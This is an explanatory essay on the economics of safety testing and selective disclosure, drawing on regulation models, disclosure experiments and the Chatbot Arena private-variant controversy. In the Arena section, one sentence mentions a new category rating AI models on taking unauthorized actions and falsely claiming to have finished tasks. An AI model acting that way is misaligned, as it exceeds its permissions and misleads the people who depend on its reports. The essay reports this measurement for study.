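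It is less clear whether the regulator's commitment is better for society than the firm's. If tests were free and delay harmless, a powerful regulator would learn the truth, while a firm in control would stop at 2/3. When tests cost money and delay is harmful, Henry and Ottaviani find that the firm always abandons research too early from society's point of view, though the problem is smallest when the firm is in control. A demanding regulator can also approve too few products, because it ignores what approval is worth to the firm.

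They measure society's interest by adding the two sides' gains. In the example, if approval is worth 10 to the firm, the total is 6.3 when the regulator can commit and 5.4 when the firm can. If approval is worth 20, the totals are 8.0 and 9.8. The total is higher under the firm's control once approval is worth more than about 13. Higher research costs or greater losses from delay can have the same effect.

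This ranking weighs a dollar of the firm's profit the same as a dollar of harm to users. Someone who gave profits less weight would favor regulator control for a wider range of costs. The ranking also leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm whom the regulator doesn't represent.

### When the favored side stays silent

So far the truth has been fixed, but the safety of a system that receives frequent updates may change from week to week. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) studies two parties who report on a condition that keeps switching between two states. Both always know the current state and can't lie about it. They can choose only how often to report each state, within a limited budget.

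Suppose the system is unsafe 60% of the time. With no reports, an observer who wants to be right as often as possible assumes by default that it is unsafe. The developer wants the observer to believe it is safe, and a critic wants the opposite, so the default favors the critic. The critic chooses a reporting policy first, and the developer responds. The observer then either believes the latest report until a new one arrives or ignores all reports and keeps to the default.

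The observer would ignore a developer who reported only safe periods, since the observer's information would be out of date whenever the system became unsafe. The developer must therefore use part of its budget to report unsafe periods. In the paper's numerical example, the observer needs reports of unsafe periods at a rate of at least 1. With a budget of 2, the developer uses 1 for these reports and 1 for favorable ones, and the observer believes that the system is safe 40% of the time.

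If the critic also reports unsafe periods at a rate of 1, the observer gets the required bad news from the critic. The developer can then use its whole budget for good news. The critic's truthful reports make the developer's reports worth following, and the observer believes that the system is safe 53% of the time.

Only reports beyond that minimum help the critic. At a rate of 2, the observer's belief in safety is back to 40%, and at 4 it falls to 30%. Gundogan and Bastopcu prove that if the developer has enough budget to persuade the observer by itself, the critic's best policy is either silence or full effort. Here the critic should stay silent if its budget is below 2 and use all of it if it is above 2. If the developer's budget is below about 1.16, the critic should stay silent whatever its own budget.

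The observer has more reason than the critic to want full effort. When the critic is silent, the observer is right 60% of the time, the same as with no reports, because the developer admits only as much bad news as it must. When the critic has a budget of exactly 2, silence and full effort are equally good for the developer and the critic, but full effort makes the observer right 66% of the time. With a budget of 4, this rises to 70%.

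The result also depends on how a given total budget is divided. With a combined budget of 8, the observer is at 60% if a single party has all of it. If the developer has 3.5 and the critic has 4.5, the observer is at about 74%, which is the best possible result for an observer who uses reports in this way.

The observer in this model infers nothing from silence. A more careful observer might notice that the developer usually reports good news quickly, and take a long gap as a sign that the system had become unsafe. Gundogan and Bastopcu leave that case to future work, so their result about silence or full effort applies only to observers who keep relying on the last report.

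### Fees that keep unsafe applicants away

Regulators can also influence who asks for approval in the first place. Suppose a developer knows that its system is unsafe and must pay a fee to be tested. It earns a reward if the system passes and nothing if it fails. Applying is profitable if

probability that an unsafe system passes × reward > fee

With a fee of $1 million and a reward of $10 million, a test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems is strict enough to deter unsafe applicants, because they would pay $1 million for an expected reward of $0.5 million. If the reward is $100 million, their expected reward rises to $5 million, so they apply. To deter them, the regulator must raise the fee to $5 million or reduce the rate of false passes to 1%.

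Who applies can greatly change the share of approved systems that are unsafe, even when the test stays the same. Suppose there are 10 safe systems, which pass 80% of the time, and 90 unsafe ones, which pass 5% of the time. If everyone applies, 8 safe systems and 4.5 unsafe ones pass on average, so 36% of the approved systems are unsafe. If the fee keeps the unsafe ones away, no approved system is unsafe. A conventional 5% error rate is therefore of little use unless we also know what the applicants stand to gain.

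The fee must also be low enough that developers of safe systems still apply. Their systems have an 80% chance of passing, so they apply as long as the fee is below 80% of the reward. The range of workable fees is narrower when the developer controls when testing stops. In the earlier example, safe systems always won approval eventually and unsafe ones did so half the time, so the fee would have to be between half the reward and all of it. The regulator would also have to keep testing even after the fee had left only safe applicants, because otherwise developers of unsafe systems would apply again.

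*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to AI providers whose systems a regulator can test only from the outside. The regulator offers licenses instead of a simple pass or fail. Each license sets how much a provider may charge, up to some maximum, based on its test results. The aim is for every provider that meets the requirement to enter the market and every other provider to stay out.

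They prove that this is possible only for certain requirements. Any random mixture of systems that break the rule must also break it. (The set of test-result distributions that break the rule must also include its boundary, a more technical condition.)

A requirement to be at least somewhat accurate for everyone can fail this condition. Suppose a system must be more than 70% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model is 95% accurate for the first group and 60% for the second, and another is the reverse. Neither model meets the requirement, but a provider that sends each query to one of the two at random does, because it is 77.5% accurate for each group.

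No license can admit the mixture and keep out both models. The mixture's expected income is the average of the two models' expected incomes under the same license, so if it exceeds the entry fee, at least one of theirs does too. The regulator must therefore either admit a provider that breaks the rule or keep out one that meets it.

Singh and colleagues describe such mixing as a way around the rule, since neither model has improved. One could also argue that users in both groups do get the required accuracy. Either way, the problem can arise whenever providers must meet every item on a regulator's checklist, even if the regulator could enforce each item separately. A cautious regulator can treat all such mixtures as violations, but it then turns away some providers that meet the rule.

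These guarantees depend on providers knowing how their systems will perform and applying only when they expect to profit. A provider that wrongly believes its system is safe will still pay the fee and apply, so the regulator can rely only on the test.

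## Tests run in private and the rules on disclosing them

A developer that tests in private can see a result before deciding whether to disclose it. Economists call it selective reporting when the developer publishes the good results and withholds the bad ones. Whether this misleads the regulator depends largely on what the regulator knows about the testing.

### Why silence can count as bad news

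Suppose everyone knows that a developer has run one private test of its system. The three possible results are equally likely, and would put the probability that the system is safe at 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. The developer can't fake a result, but it can stay silent. Its income rises with the public belief that the system is safe, perhaps because customers pay more for a system they trust.

If developers stayed silent whatever the result, the public belief would stay at the average, 0.5. A developer with the best result would then do better to publish it. Once those developers publish, silence means that the result was one of the other two, and so on down:

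| Results that developers keep silent about | Public belief after silence | Who would rather publish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 | Developers with 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.3 | Developers with 0.5 |
| 0.1 only | 0.1 | Nobody |

In the end, the regulator can infer the worst result from silence as clearly as if the developer had published it. This is called unraveling, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed it in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Brocas and Carrillo use it to extend their model to private tests. If the developer can prove everything it has learned, a skeptical regulator treats any missing result as bad, so the outcome is the same as if every result had been public from the start. The developer can still gain by choosing when to stop testing, but not by hiding what it found.

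Unraveling needs a regulator that draws the right conclusion from silence. A regulator that treated silence as no news would stay at 0.5 and overrate every system with the worst result. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for this error if the informed parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A critic who also knew the result would publish it whenever the developer didn't, and the regulator could simply believe what it was shown.

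### When nobody knows whether there was a test

The argument fails if a silent developer might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His explanation was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one.

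In the example, suppose half of all developers have run no test and can't prove that they haven't. Developers with results of 0.9 and 0.5 still publish. The silent developers are those with untested systems, which are safe half the time, and those with the worst result, 0.1. The public therefore gives a silent developer's system a 0.4 probability of being safe. A developer with the worst result gains 0.3 by hiding it, while a developer with no result loses 0.1 because others might be hiding a bad one.

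Hiding a result works better when more developers have none. If only 10% of developers are untested, silence lowers the belief to 0.2, but if 90% are untested, the belief stays at 0.49. In the lecture slides *Disclosure models*, Jiang (2025) calls this the benefit of the doubt and notes that investors who give it are still skeptical of silence.

### Testing until something passes

A developer who tests in private can also repeat a test until it passes and report only the pass. Suppose a safe system passes a test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time, and the tries are independent. An unsafe system then has a 0.95 × 0.95 chance of failing twice in a row, and so on, so

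chance of at least one false pass in n tries = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The public belief starts at 0.5. A naive reader takes a reported pass at face value, as if it came from the only test. A careful reader knows how many tries the developer could have made and allows for them:

| Tries available | Safe systems with a pass to report | Unsafe systems with a pass to report | Naive reader's belief after a pass | Careful reader's belief after a pass |
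|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 23% | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 20 | Practically 100% | 64% | 0.94 | 0.61 |

With a decision threshold of 2/3, the careful regulator accepts a reported pass if the developer could have made up to 13 tries, and ignores it otherwise. The naive regulator always accepts it. With the earlier losses of 50 for approving an unsafe system and 25 for refusing a safe one, the naive regulator loses 375 on every 100 systems when developers get one try, about 570 when they get five and about 1,600 when they get 20, which is more than the 1,250 it would lose by refusing every system.

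Publishing the failures would expose the problem. One failure reported alongside the pass would lower the belief from 0.94 to 0.77, and two would lower it to 0.41.

The careful reader in the table knows how many tries were possible, which real readers often don't. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study a decision-maker who can't see how many tests were run. One of their examples is a girl who wants to go to a party and tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. The parents know that this is true, but not how many other friends she asked.

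In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the interested party decides after each result whether to keep testing. The decision-maker can work out this plan but not how many tests it led to, and so can't count the missing results as failures. Felgenhauer and Schulte contrast this with an earlier model by Henry, in which the interested party fixes the amount of testing in advance. The decision-maker can then work out how many tests there were and count every missing result as a failure.

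A reported pass can still be evidence of safety, because tests cost money and failures discourage developers from continuing. Suppose each test costs 2% of the value of approval. An unsafe system needs 20 tries on average for each pass, which costs 40% of that value, while a safe system needs 1.25 tries, which cost 2.5%. If the regulator requires only one or two passes, even a developer who is sure that its system is unsafe profits on average by testing until it gets them. Every developer then eventually gets the required passes, so they don't show whether a system is safe.

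If the regulator asks for three passes, testing until they are obtained would cost the developer of an unsafe system, on average, 120% of the value of approval. A developer who doesn't know whether its system is safe does best to quit if the first three tests all fail, and otherwise to continue until it has three passes. Under that plan, 99% of safe systems and 14% of unsafe ones get three passes, so three reported passes justify a 0.87 probability that the system is safe, compared with 0.9998 if no other tests had been run.

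Felgenhauer and Schulte call the number of favorable results that persuades the decision-maker the standard of evidence. This standard has to rise with what the interested party stands to gain. If tests cost only 1% of the value of approval, the regulator in the example must ask for six passes, so three reports that would be convincing from one developer are worthless from another with more at stake. The developer facing that six-pass standard can't persuade a regulator that can read only five reports. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that persuasion is impossible whenever the number of results one can present is limited and the stakes are high enough.

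In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the interested party design its tests and hide their results. They found that the party gives the decision-maker better information than it would if it tested in public, but persuades less often.

For example, suppose the developer uses a test that safe systems always pass, and chooses how often unsafe ones pass too. If testing is public, it chooses 50%, which makes a pass just strong enough to persuade the regulator. If testing is private, the regulator knows that a developer whose system failed this test would run it again, so a pass is convincing only if the test is strict enough that a rerun isn't worth its cost. If a rerun costs 2% of the value of approval, unsafe systems must pass at most 2% of the time. At 2%, the approval rate falls from 75% to 51%, and a system that passes has a 98% chance of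 being safe. A developer with more to gain needs a stricter test, which fits Felgenhauer and Loerke's finding that decisions improve as the stakes rise.

### How people read selected evidence

These calculations assume that readers discount correctly. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026) with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University. An urn was red or yellow with equal probability and held balls lettered A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were A's and 10% were D's, and the yellow urn had the reverse. A sender saw the urn's color and a sample of its balls, and could show some of them to a receiver, who then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones.

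The six versions of the game differed in how many balls the sender had (one, three, 10 or 50) and how many they could show (one or three). Everyone knew both numbers. Each student played 30 rounds in one version and one role, and the analysis uses the last 15.

When senders could show every ball they had, they showed only about two thirds of them, often hiding bad ones. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed nearly as many as they were allowed to, but picked the best. If an A counts as 4 and a D or a missing ball counts as 1, the average score shown by senders limited to one ball rose from 2.31 when they had one ball to 3.63 when they had 10.

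Receivers did become more skeptical when the sender had more balls to choose from. A single A raised the average guess to 0.82 when it was the sender's only ball, exactly the guess it justified. When the sender had 50 balls, the average guess was 0.64. But with 50 draws, 99.5% of senders with a yellow urn have an A to show, so if all senders showed their best ball, an A would justify a guess of only 0.50.

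Farina and colleagues describe a minority of senders as deception-averse because they showed balls with good letters when the urn was red but withheld them when it was yellow. When senders could show three balls out of 50, this group made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played close to the theory's prediction. Their restraint made messages more informative than the theory predicted.

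The table gives the correlation of the true color with the guess that theory predicts, with the best guess a receiver could have made from the senders' actual messages, and with the guess receivers made.

| Balls shown / available | Theory | Best possible guess | Actual guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 / 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 / 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 / 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
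| 3 / 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 / 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Giving the sender more balls to choose from can help the receiver. A careful receiver learns more from the best three balls out of 10 than from three out of three, because a sender who has 10 balls and still can't show three A's probably has a yellow urn. With 50 balls, almost any sender can show three A's, so the receiver learns little from seeing them.

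Receivers were too optimistic on average in every version. When senders could show all their balls but showed none, guesses were 10 to 15 percentage points too high. When senders could choose among many balls and showed as many as allowed, guesses were about 5 to 12 points too high. The mistakes were similar in size, but selection caused more error overall because it was far more common than silence.

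A rule requiring senders to show the full number of balls would therefore do little where the problem is selection. Even where senders could only hide balls, Farina and colleagues' simulation of such a rule left the correlation at 0.32, or raised it to 0.34 if receivers also interpreted the balls correctly. The rule stops some senders from hiding bad letters, but it also makes deception-averse senders show good letters that are misleading.

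Receivers in this experiment knew how many balls each sender had, and learned after every round what the sender had held back. A regulator or customer often doesn't know how much evidence there was or what was withheld. The experiment may therefore understate how badly people read selected evidence elsewhere.

### Private variants on a public AI ranking

AI developers have been able to choose which private results to publish on Chatbot Arena, one of the field's best-known rankings, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The site shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. It then turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

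Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model in private and published only the score of the one they released. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main ranking and 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main ranking between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

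Each score is an estimate with some error. If a company publishes the highest of several scores, that score will be too high on average, even if every variant is equally good, because the highest score tends to be one whose error was upward. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

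Arena replied, correctly, that the two scores for the identical model were within the expected error. The errors ran to about 20 points either way, and if those are 95% intervals, two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average. But errors of that size are enough for selection to inflate a score, because the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

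Singh and colleagues' simulated gains are much larger but inconsistent, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation's results depend on the assumed spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers chose themselves. Arena calculated that testing 50 variants inflates the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

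New votes dilute the error. If a model has 2,000 votes from before its release and then gets 2,000 more, about half of the initial inflation remains as long as the old votes still count. Arena also pointed out that companies may pick a variant because it really is better, and that a good benchmark should help them find it. That gain is real, but it is a gain in how much Arena's voters like the model. Meta, for example, entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customized for human preference. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

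Private testing also helped the companies collect more user prompts, since each variant received some. In Singh and colleagues' own trial, going from one variant to three raised their share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained models with different amounts of data from the ranking, and the win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% with no such data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training data. Arena replied that this benchmark has 500 fixed items and uses a language model as its judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

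Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. LMArena, which runs the ranking, now earns money from the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced that it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other firms, and that annualized sales had passed $30 million within four months of the product's launch in September 2025. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which cites an October 2026 TechCrunch report, that figure had reached $100 million by June.

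Singh and colleagues mainly asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. In its revised policy of September 2025, LMArena (2025) instead allowed every company to test multiple variants, within the limits of its system. It also marked the score of a model first tested in private as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after release.

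Arena's current policy (2026) still sets no fixed cap on the number of variants a company can test, and results for unreleased variants still go only to the company. But once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, so a company can't end the voting while its model is ahead. A company that shows a model on Arena shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. The last two rules prevent some of what happened with Llama 4, and new votes reduce the score inflation, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tested to get its score.

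The same problem could soon matter for safety as well as popularity. UA.News reports that Arena has added a category in which it rates models on behavior such as taking unauthorized actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A rule requiring developers to publish every test they run is meant to prevent hidden results, but a developer can comply by not testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made this argument in 1985 about sellers who can test their own products.

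Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a system they know is safe, nothing for one they know is unsafe, and 50 for one that is equally likely to be either. A perfect test is free, and nobody else can see whether the seller has run it. If disclosure is voluntary and buyers pay 50 for a system with no published result, every seller will test, then publish a good result and sell for 100, or hide a bad one and sell for 50. Buyers expect this, so they assume that an unpublished result is bad and pay nothing. All sellers then have to test and publish, and buyers learn which systems are safe.

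Now suppose the law requires sellers to publish any test they run. Buyers can then be sure that a silent seller has run no test, so they pay 50. Testing would bring the seller 100 or nothing with equal probability, which is 50 on average, so even a small cost or a dislike of risk is enough to deter it. The disclosure rule therefore leaves buyers with no information, when they would have had all of it without the rule.

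Less testing isn't always a loss. In 1994, Steven Shavell compared the two rules when tests cost money and sometimes help buyers use what they buy better. Suppose a system known to be unsafe is worth 40, because its buyer can keep it to harmless tasks. Testing then raises a system's average value from 50 to 70, so a test is worth running if it costs less than 20.

Under a duty to disclose, the seller receives that gain of 20 through the price and makes the right choice about testing. Voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing. A seller who is the only one to test can get 100 for a good result, or hide a bad one and still sell at 50. The average is 75, which is 25 more than the price without a test, so the seller will pay up to 25 for a test that is worth only 20.

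Shavell's conclusion depends on the price reflecting the test's full value. If an unsafe system harms people who neither buy nor sell it, the price doesn't reflect their losses. A duty to disclose can then prevent tests that are well worth running.

### When a company has safety standards of its own

A dangerous product can damage the company that sells it, so companies don't always want approval regardless of the truth. In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) considers a company that is less cautious than its regulator but would still withdraw a product it thought dangerous enough. The product is already on sale, and further tests are free until a deadline.

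Suppose the product is safe with probability 0.75, and the regulator keeps it on the market as long as that probability is at least 2/3. One more test is possible. It would prove a safe product safe 60% of the time and an unsafe one unsafe 20% of the time, and would otherwise give an unclear result, which lowers the probability of safety to 0.6. For every 100 such products:

| What happens | Unsafe products kept | Safe products withdrawn | Regulator's loss |
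|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 25 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Private test, with only proof of danger published | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Public test | 0 | 30 | 750 |

The regulator would do best if the company ran a public test. But suppose the company wants to keep selling unless the probability that the product is safe falls below 0.4. It expects that a public test would often lead to an unwanted withdrawal after an unclear result, so it won't run one. It can test in private without that risk. If the result proves that the product is dangerous, the company tells the regulator, and both want to withdraw it. Otherwise the company says nothing, and the regulator infers a 79% chance that the product is safe and leaves it on sale. Both do better than they would without a test.

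If the company's own limit is 0.57 instead, it will run the test even in public, because it cares more about catching unsafe products. It would still keep selling after an unclear result if it could hide that result. In this case, private testing helps the company but raises the regulator's loss from 750 to 1,000.

This matches Herresthal's general result for a regulator that starts out in favor of keeping the product. Public registers of tests help when the company and regulator nearly agree, but can hurt both when they disagree strongly. The benefit of private testing depends on the company also withholding proof of safety. If it published that proof, silence after an unclear result would no longer be enough to keep the product on sale. Herresthal notes that private testing may have several possible outcomes and studies the one best for the company.

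### Liability for what a company knew

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn something because knowing it would harm one's interests or create duties. Liability law can encourage it. Suppose releasing a system is worth 100 to a developer, there is an even chance that the system is unsafe, and a court will make the developer pay 150 for an unsafe release only if the developer knew of the danger. A developer who runs a free and perfect test will release only safe systems and earn 50 on average. Without the test, the developer can release every system and earn 100, because it is not liable for dangers it didn't know about.

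If the developer had to pay whether or not it knew, releasing without a test would bring 100 minus half of 150, or 25. Testing first would still bring 50, so the developer would pay up to 25 for the test. Liability that doesn't depend on knowledge removes the reason to stay ignorant, but it also makes a developer pay for harm that no test could have found.

The law can instead punish failure to investigate. Many legal systems already hold companies responsible for dangers they should have known about. In the example, a developer who skips the test earns 100 minus 75p, where p is the chance that, after an unsafe release, a court will hold it liable for not testing. Testing is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. The rule therefore works best where there is an accepted test that a careful developer would have run. It works less well for new kinds of system, where the developer can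 argue that nobody knew what to look for.

Penalties for failing to report can't replace such a rule, because a company can avoid having test results to report by not testing. In January 2015, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration fined Honda $70 million after the company failed to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years, but Honda had no similar way to avoid receiving those claims.

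### What each remedy closes

Hidden failures, missing tests and fear of liability call for different rules, and a rule that deals with one can make another worse.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering every test before it starts | Hidden tests and uncounted tries | Running no test |
| A duty to run a specified test | Choosing not to look | Selective reporting of any other tests |
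| Protection for results found and reported in good faith | Avoiding a test for fear of liability | Avoiding a test for fear of losing approval or sales |

Registration lets a regulator draw conclusions from unpublished results again. If the regulator can see that a developer registered 20 tests and published one pass, it can treat the other 19 as failures, so the developer has no reason to hide any that passed. In theory this works even without a duty to publish. But in Farina and colleagues' experiment, people who knew that a sender had hidden something still guessed too high, so a register probably needs a publication rule as well. It also has to cover every test, because a developer that can try a test privately and register it only once it expects a pass can still report selectively, and its results will look more credible.

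Registration alone gives no one a reason to start testing, and in Herresthal's model it can discourage companies that would have tested in private. A duty to test deals with this directly. It also means everyone knows that a result exists, so they won't mistake a company's silence for a lack of information. But someone has to enforce the duty, and Herresthal reports that drug companies often fail to carry out the studies that regulators request after approval. One critic she quotes observed that the regulator's only real sanction was to take the drug off the market, which often wouldn't serve public health.

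The rule must also specify the test, or the developer can choose a weak one. Farina and colleagues compare this with an employer who asks every applicant about the same parts of their work history instead of letting them choose what to mention. Fixing the topic can lose some information. In their experiment, receivers learned slightly more from the best three results out of 10 than from all three results in a pool of three. In their theory, asking for more results from the same pool always helps if the reader has time for them.

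Protecting good-faith results reduces what a developer loses by finding a fault. Suppose a developer has already released a system, and finding a fault would cost it 60 in claims for past harm and 40 in lost sales, while an early repair would save it 50. Without protection, the discovery would cost 100 and save 50, so the developer would rather not look. If the law waived the claims for past harm when a developer reported a fault promptly, the discovery would cost only 40 and still save 50, so the developer would have a financial reason to look. The people already harmed would bear the cost of the waiver unless someone else compensated them. Even with the waiver, the developer would still not look if the lost sales came to more than 50.

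## Experiments on who stops looking: people and AI models

A developer that would lose sales by finding a fault has a reason not to look for one. Experiments can show whether people and AI models act on such reasons. Most study a person or model deciding alone whether to look, but one experiment studied two parties with opposed interests, as in the theory.

### Two adversaries in the laboratory

*Information gatekeepers*, by Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey, reports an experiment in which two adversaries could each pay for public evidence about an unknown state of the world, hoping to sway a decision-maker. It ran for 40 matches, and the adversaries' costs varied.

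As in Gul and Pesendorfer's contest, adversaries should hold out longer when their own evidence is cheap, and also when their rival's is expensive. Participants held out longer in both cases. Their response to the rival's cost is more telling because it suggests that they had thought about how long the rival would last, whereas anyone might buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

By the theory's standard, participants made the wrong choice 15% of the time. The over-sampling rate (buying evidence when they should have stopped) was 39%, and the under-sampling rate (stopping when they should have continued) was 8%. The 39% makes sense as a share of the choices where participants should have stopped, and the 8% as a share of those where they should have continued. The two rates can't be shares of all choices, because together they far exceed 15%, or shares of the mistakes, because they don't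 add up to 100%.

Those two rates average 15% only if stopping was the right choice under the theory about 23% of the time. So in every 100 choices, participants wrongly continued about nine times and wrongly stopped about six times. On balance they searched too much, but by less than the gap between 39% and 8% suggests.

The main departure from the theory was that participants stopped at different points, so the share who bought more evidence fell gradually around the predicted cutoff. Small errors of judgment could explain this, since stopping or continuing makes little difference near the cutoff.

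Such errors could also make over-sampling look more common than under-sampling, even if people had no preference for searching. Suppose a side should give up when it is three results behind, but people continue 95% of the time when one result behind, 65% when two behind, 35% when three behind and 5% when four behind. Their errors are symmetrical around the cutoff. But with the 60/40 tests from earlier, they would over-sample 30% of the time and under-sample 15% of the time, because they would often be one result behind, where they rarely stop by mistake, and seldom four behind, where they rarely continue by mistake. The gap in the experiment was wider than this, so participants may also have been reluctant to give up.

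Participants who should have stopped usually did, 61% of the time. The 39% over-sampling rate doesn't distinguish between a trailing party holding out too long and a leading party buying evidence that puts its lead at risk. It therefore can't show whether the leading side stopped, which is the theory's most distinctive prediction.

Participants showed little sign of learning over the 40 matches. They may have understood the game from the start, or the matches may have taught them little. Someone who gives up, for example, doesn't find out whether the next few results would have rescued them.

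### Stopping on welcome news

Unlike the adversaries, who had a decision-maker to influence, people with nobody to persuade also stop looking early when the evidence favors the conclusion they want, as Peter Ditto and David Lopez found in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one experiment, participants turned over cards with information about a student and judged how intelligent he was. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, participants who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

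In another experiment, participants used a paper strip to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented. The strip never changed color. Some believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

Ditto and Lopez concluded that people demand more evidence for conclusions they don't want. But someone with no preference might also double-check bad news, because bad news is often unlikely. Suppose one person in 100 has a deficiency and a test is right 95% of the time. After a bad result, the probability of having the deficiency is only 16%, so a second test is sensible. After a good result, the probability is 0.05%, so a second test would be almost pointless. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation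 is biased by motivation*, make this objection to studies of patients who seek a second opinion after a bad diagnosis.

They designed a game to test the effect of desirability alone. In it, 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each kind of factory sometimes made the other product. Participants could watch for as long as they liked, and earned points for a correct answer. They had also "invested" in one kind of factory, which gained them points if they were in that kind and lost them points if they were in the other. Their answer didn't affect this payoff, so wishful thinking could only lower their score.

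Participants still leaned towards the answer they wanted. They judged 53.7% of the factories to be the kind they had invested in, more than the true share. They also watched fewer items before reaching that conclusion than before reaching the opposite one, and needed a smaller proportion of the items to support it. They misjudged 31% of the unwelcome factories and 25% of the welcome ones. A second study with 92 people replicated these results.

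### A lower standard of proof or a biased reading

People might stop early on good news because they accept weaker evidence for it or because they give it too much weight. Either would make them stop sooner, so the two explanations can't be distinguished by counting the items watched. Gesiarz and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how each judgment developed over time. In this model, a person's belief moves up and down as evidence arrives until it reaches one of two boundaries, just as the public belief in the earlier calculations ends at H or L.

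If the belief starts closer to the welcome boundary, people need less evidence to reach that boundary. This is equivalent to requiring less proof for good news and more for bad news, since only the distances to the two boundaries matter. If the belief instead drifts faster when the truth is welcome, people are giving welcome evidence more weight.

The best-fitting model had a bias in both the starting point and the drift. On average, the belief started 51.2% of the way from the unwelcome boundary to the welcome one, rather than halfway. The estimated starting point favored the welcome answer for 62% of participants, and the estimated drift favored it for 87%.

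The bias in the starting point was small. By the earlier formula for reaching one belief before another, a belief with this starting point would reach the welcome boundary 51.2% of the time if the evidence favored neither side. If half of the factories were welcome ones, this bias explains at most a third of the excess in welcome verdicts. The rest would have to come mainly from how people weighed the evidence.

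More evidence gradually corrects a biased starting point, but it may not correct biased weighing, because people misjudge the new evidence too. Gesiarz and colleagues warn that biased weighing could grow as evidence accumulates, though it was modest in their game. On trials not used to fit the model, the average error in predicting judgments was 0.098 with both biases included and 0.110 with neither.

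People's reading of evidence may look biased partly because of where they look. *Motivation biases behavior but not perception* (2026) reports four experiments that separated what people saw from how they responded and where they looked. The value of an outcome biased people's responses and gaze. Gaze explained the differences in how well they saw and the biases that appeared when images were ambiguous. In the factory game, someone hoping for televisions might watch the televisions more closely than the telephones. Two people with the same public evidence could then take in different parts of it.

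These biases differ from the incentive to stop in the theory, where a developer may understand the evidence perfectly and stop at a public belief of 2/3 to protect an approval. The players in the factory game stopped early even though they had nothing to protect, and they did worse as a result.

### Choosing not to know

People sometimes avoid even one free piece of information, as Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang showed in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In their basic game, a participant chose between two options. One paid the participant $6 and a stranger $1, and the other paid each of them $5. About 74% chose the equal split.

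In another version, participants knew that the options would pay them $6 or $5, but not what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as in the basic game or swapped, in which case the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Participants could click to find out for free, but about 44% didn't. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic game, only 38% chose the equal split.

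Those two versions had only a few dozen participants, but later studies found the same pattern. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined experiments of this kind with a total of 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided the information. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

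One explanation is that people want to keep the money without feeling selfish, and not knowing gives them an excuse. Another is that those who don't click are simply selfish. They would take the $6 whatever the information was, so it is useless to them. A test is useless to a regulator for the same reason if no result could change its decision. People may also skip the information because they are in a hurry or not paying attention.

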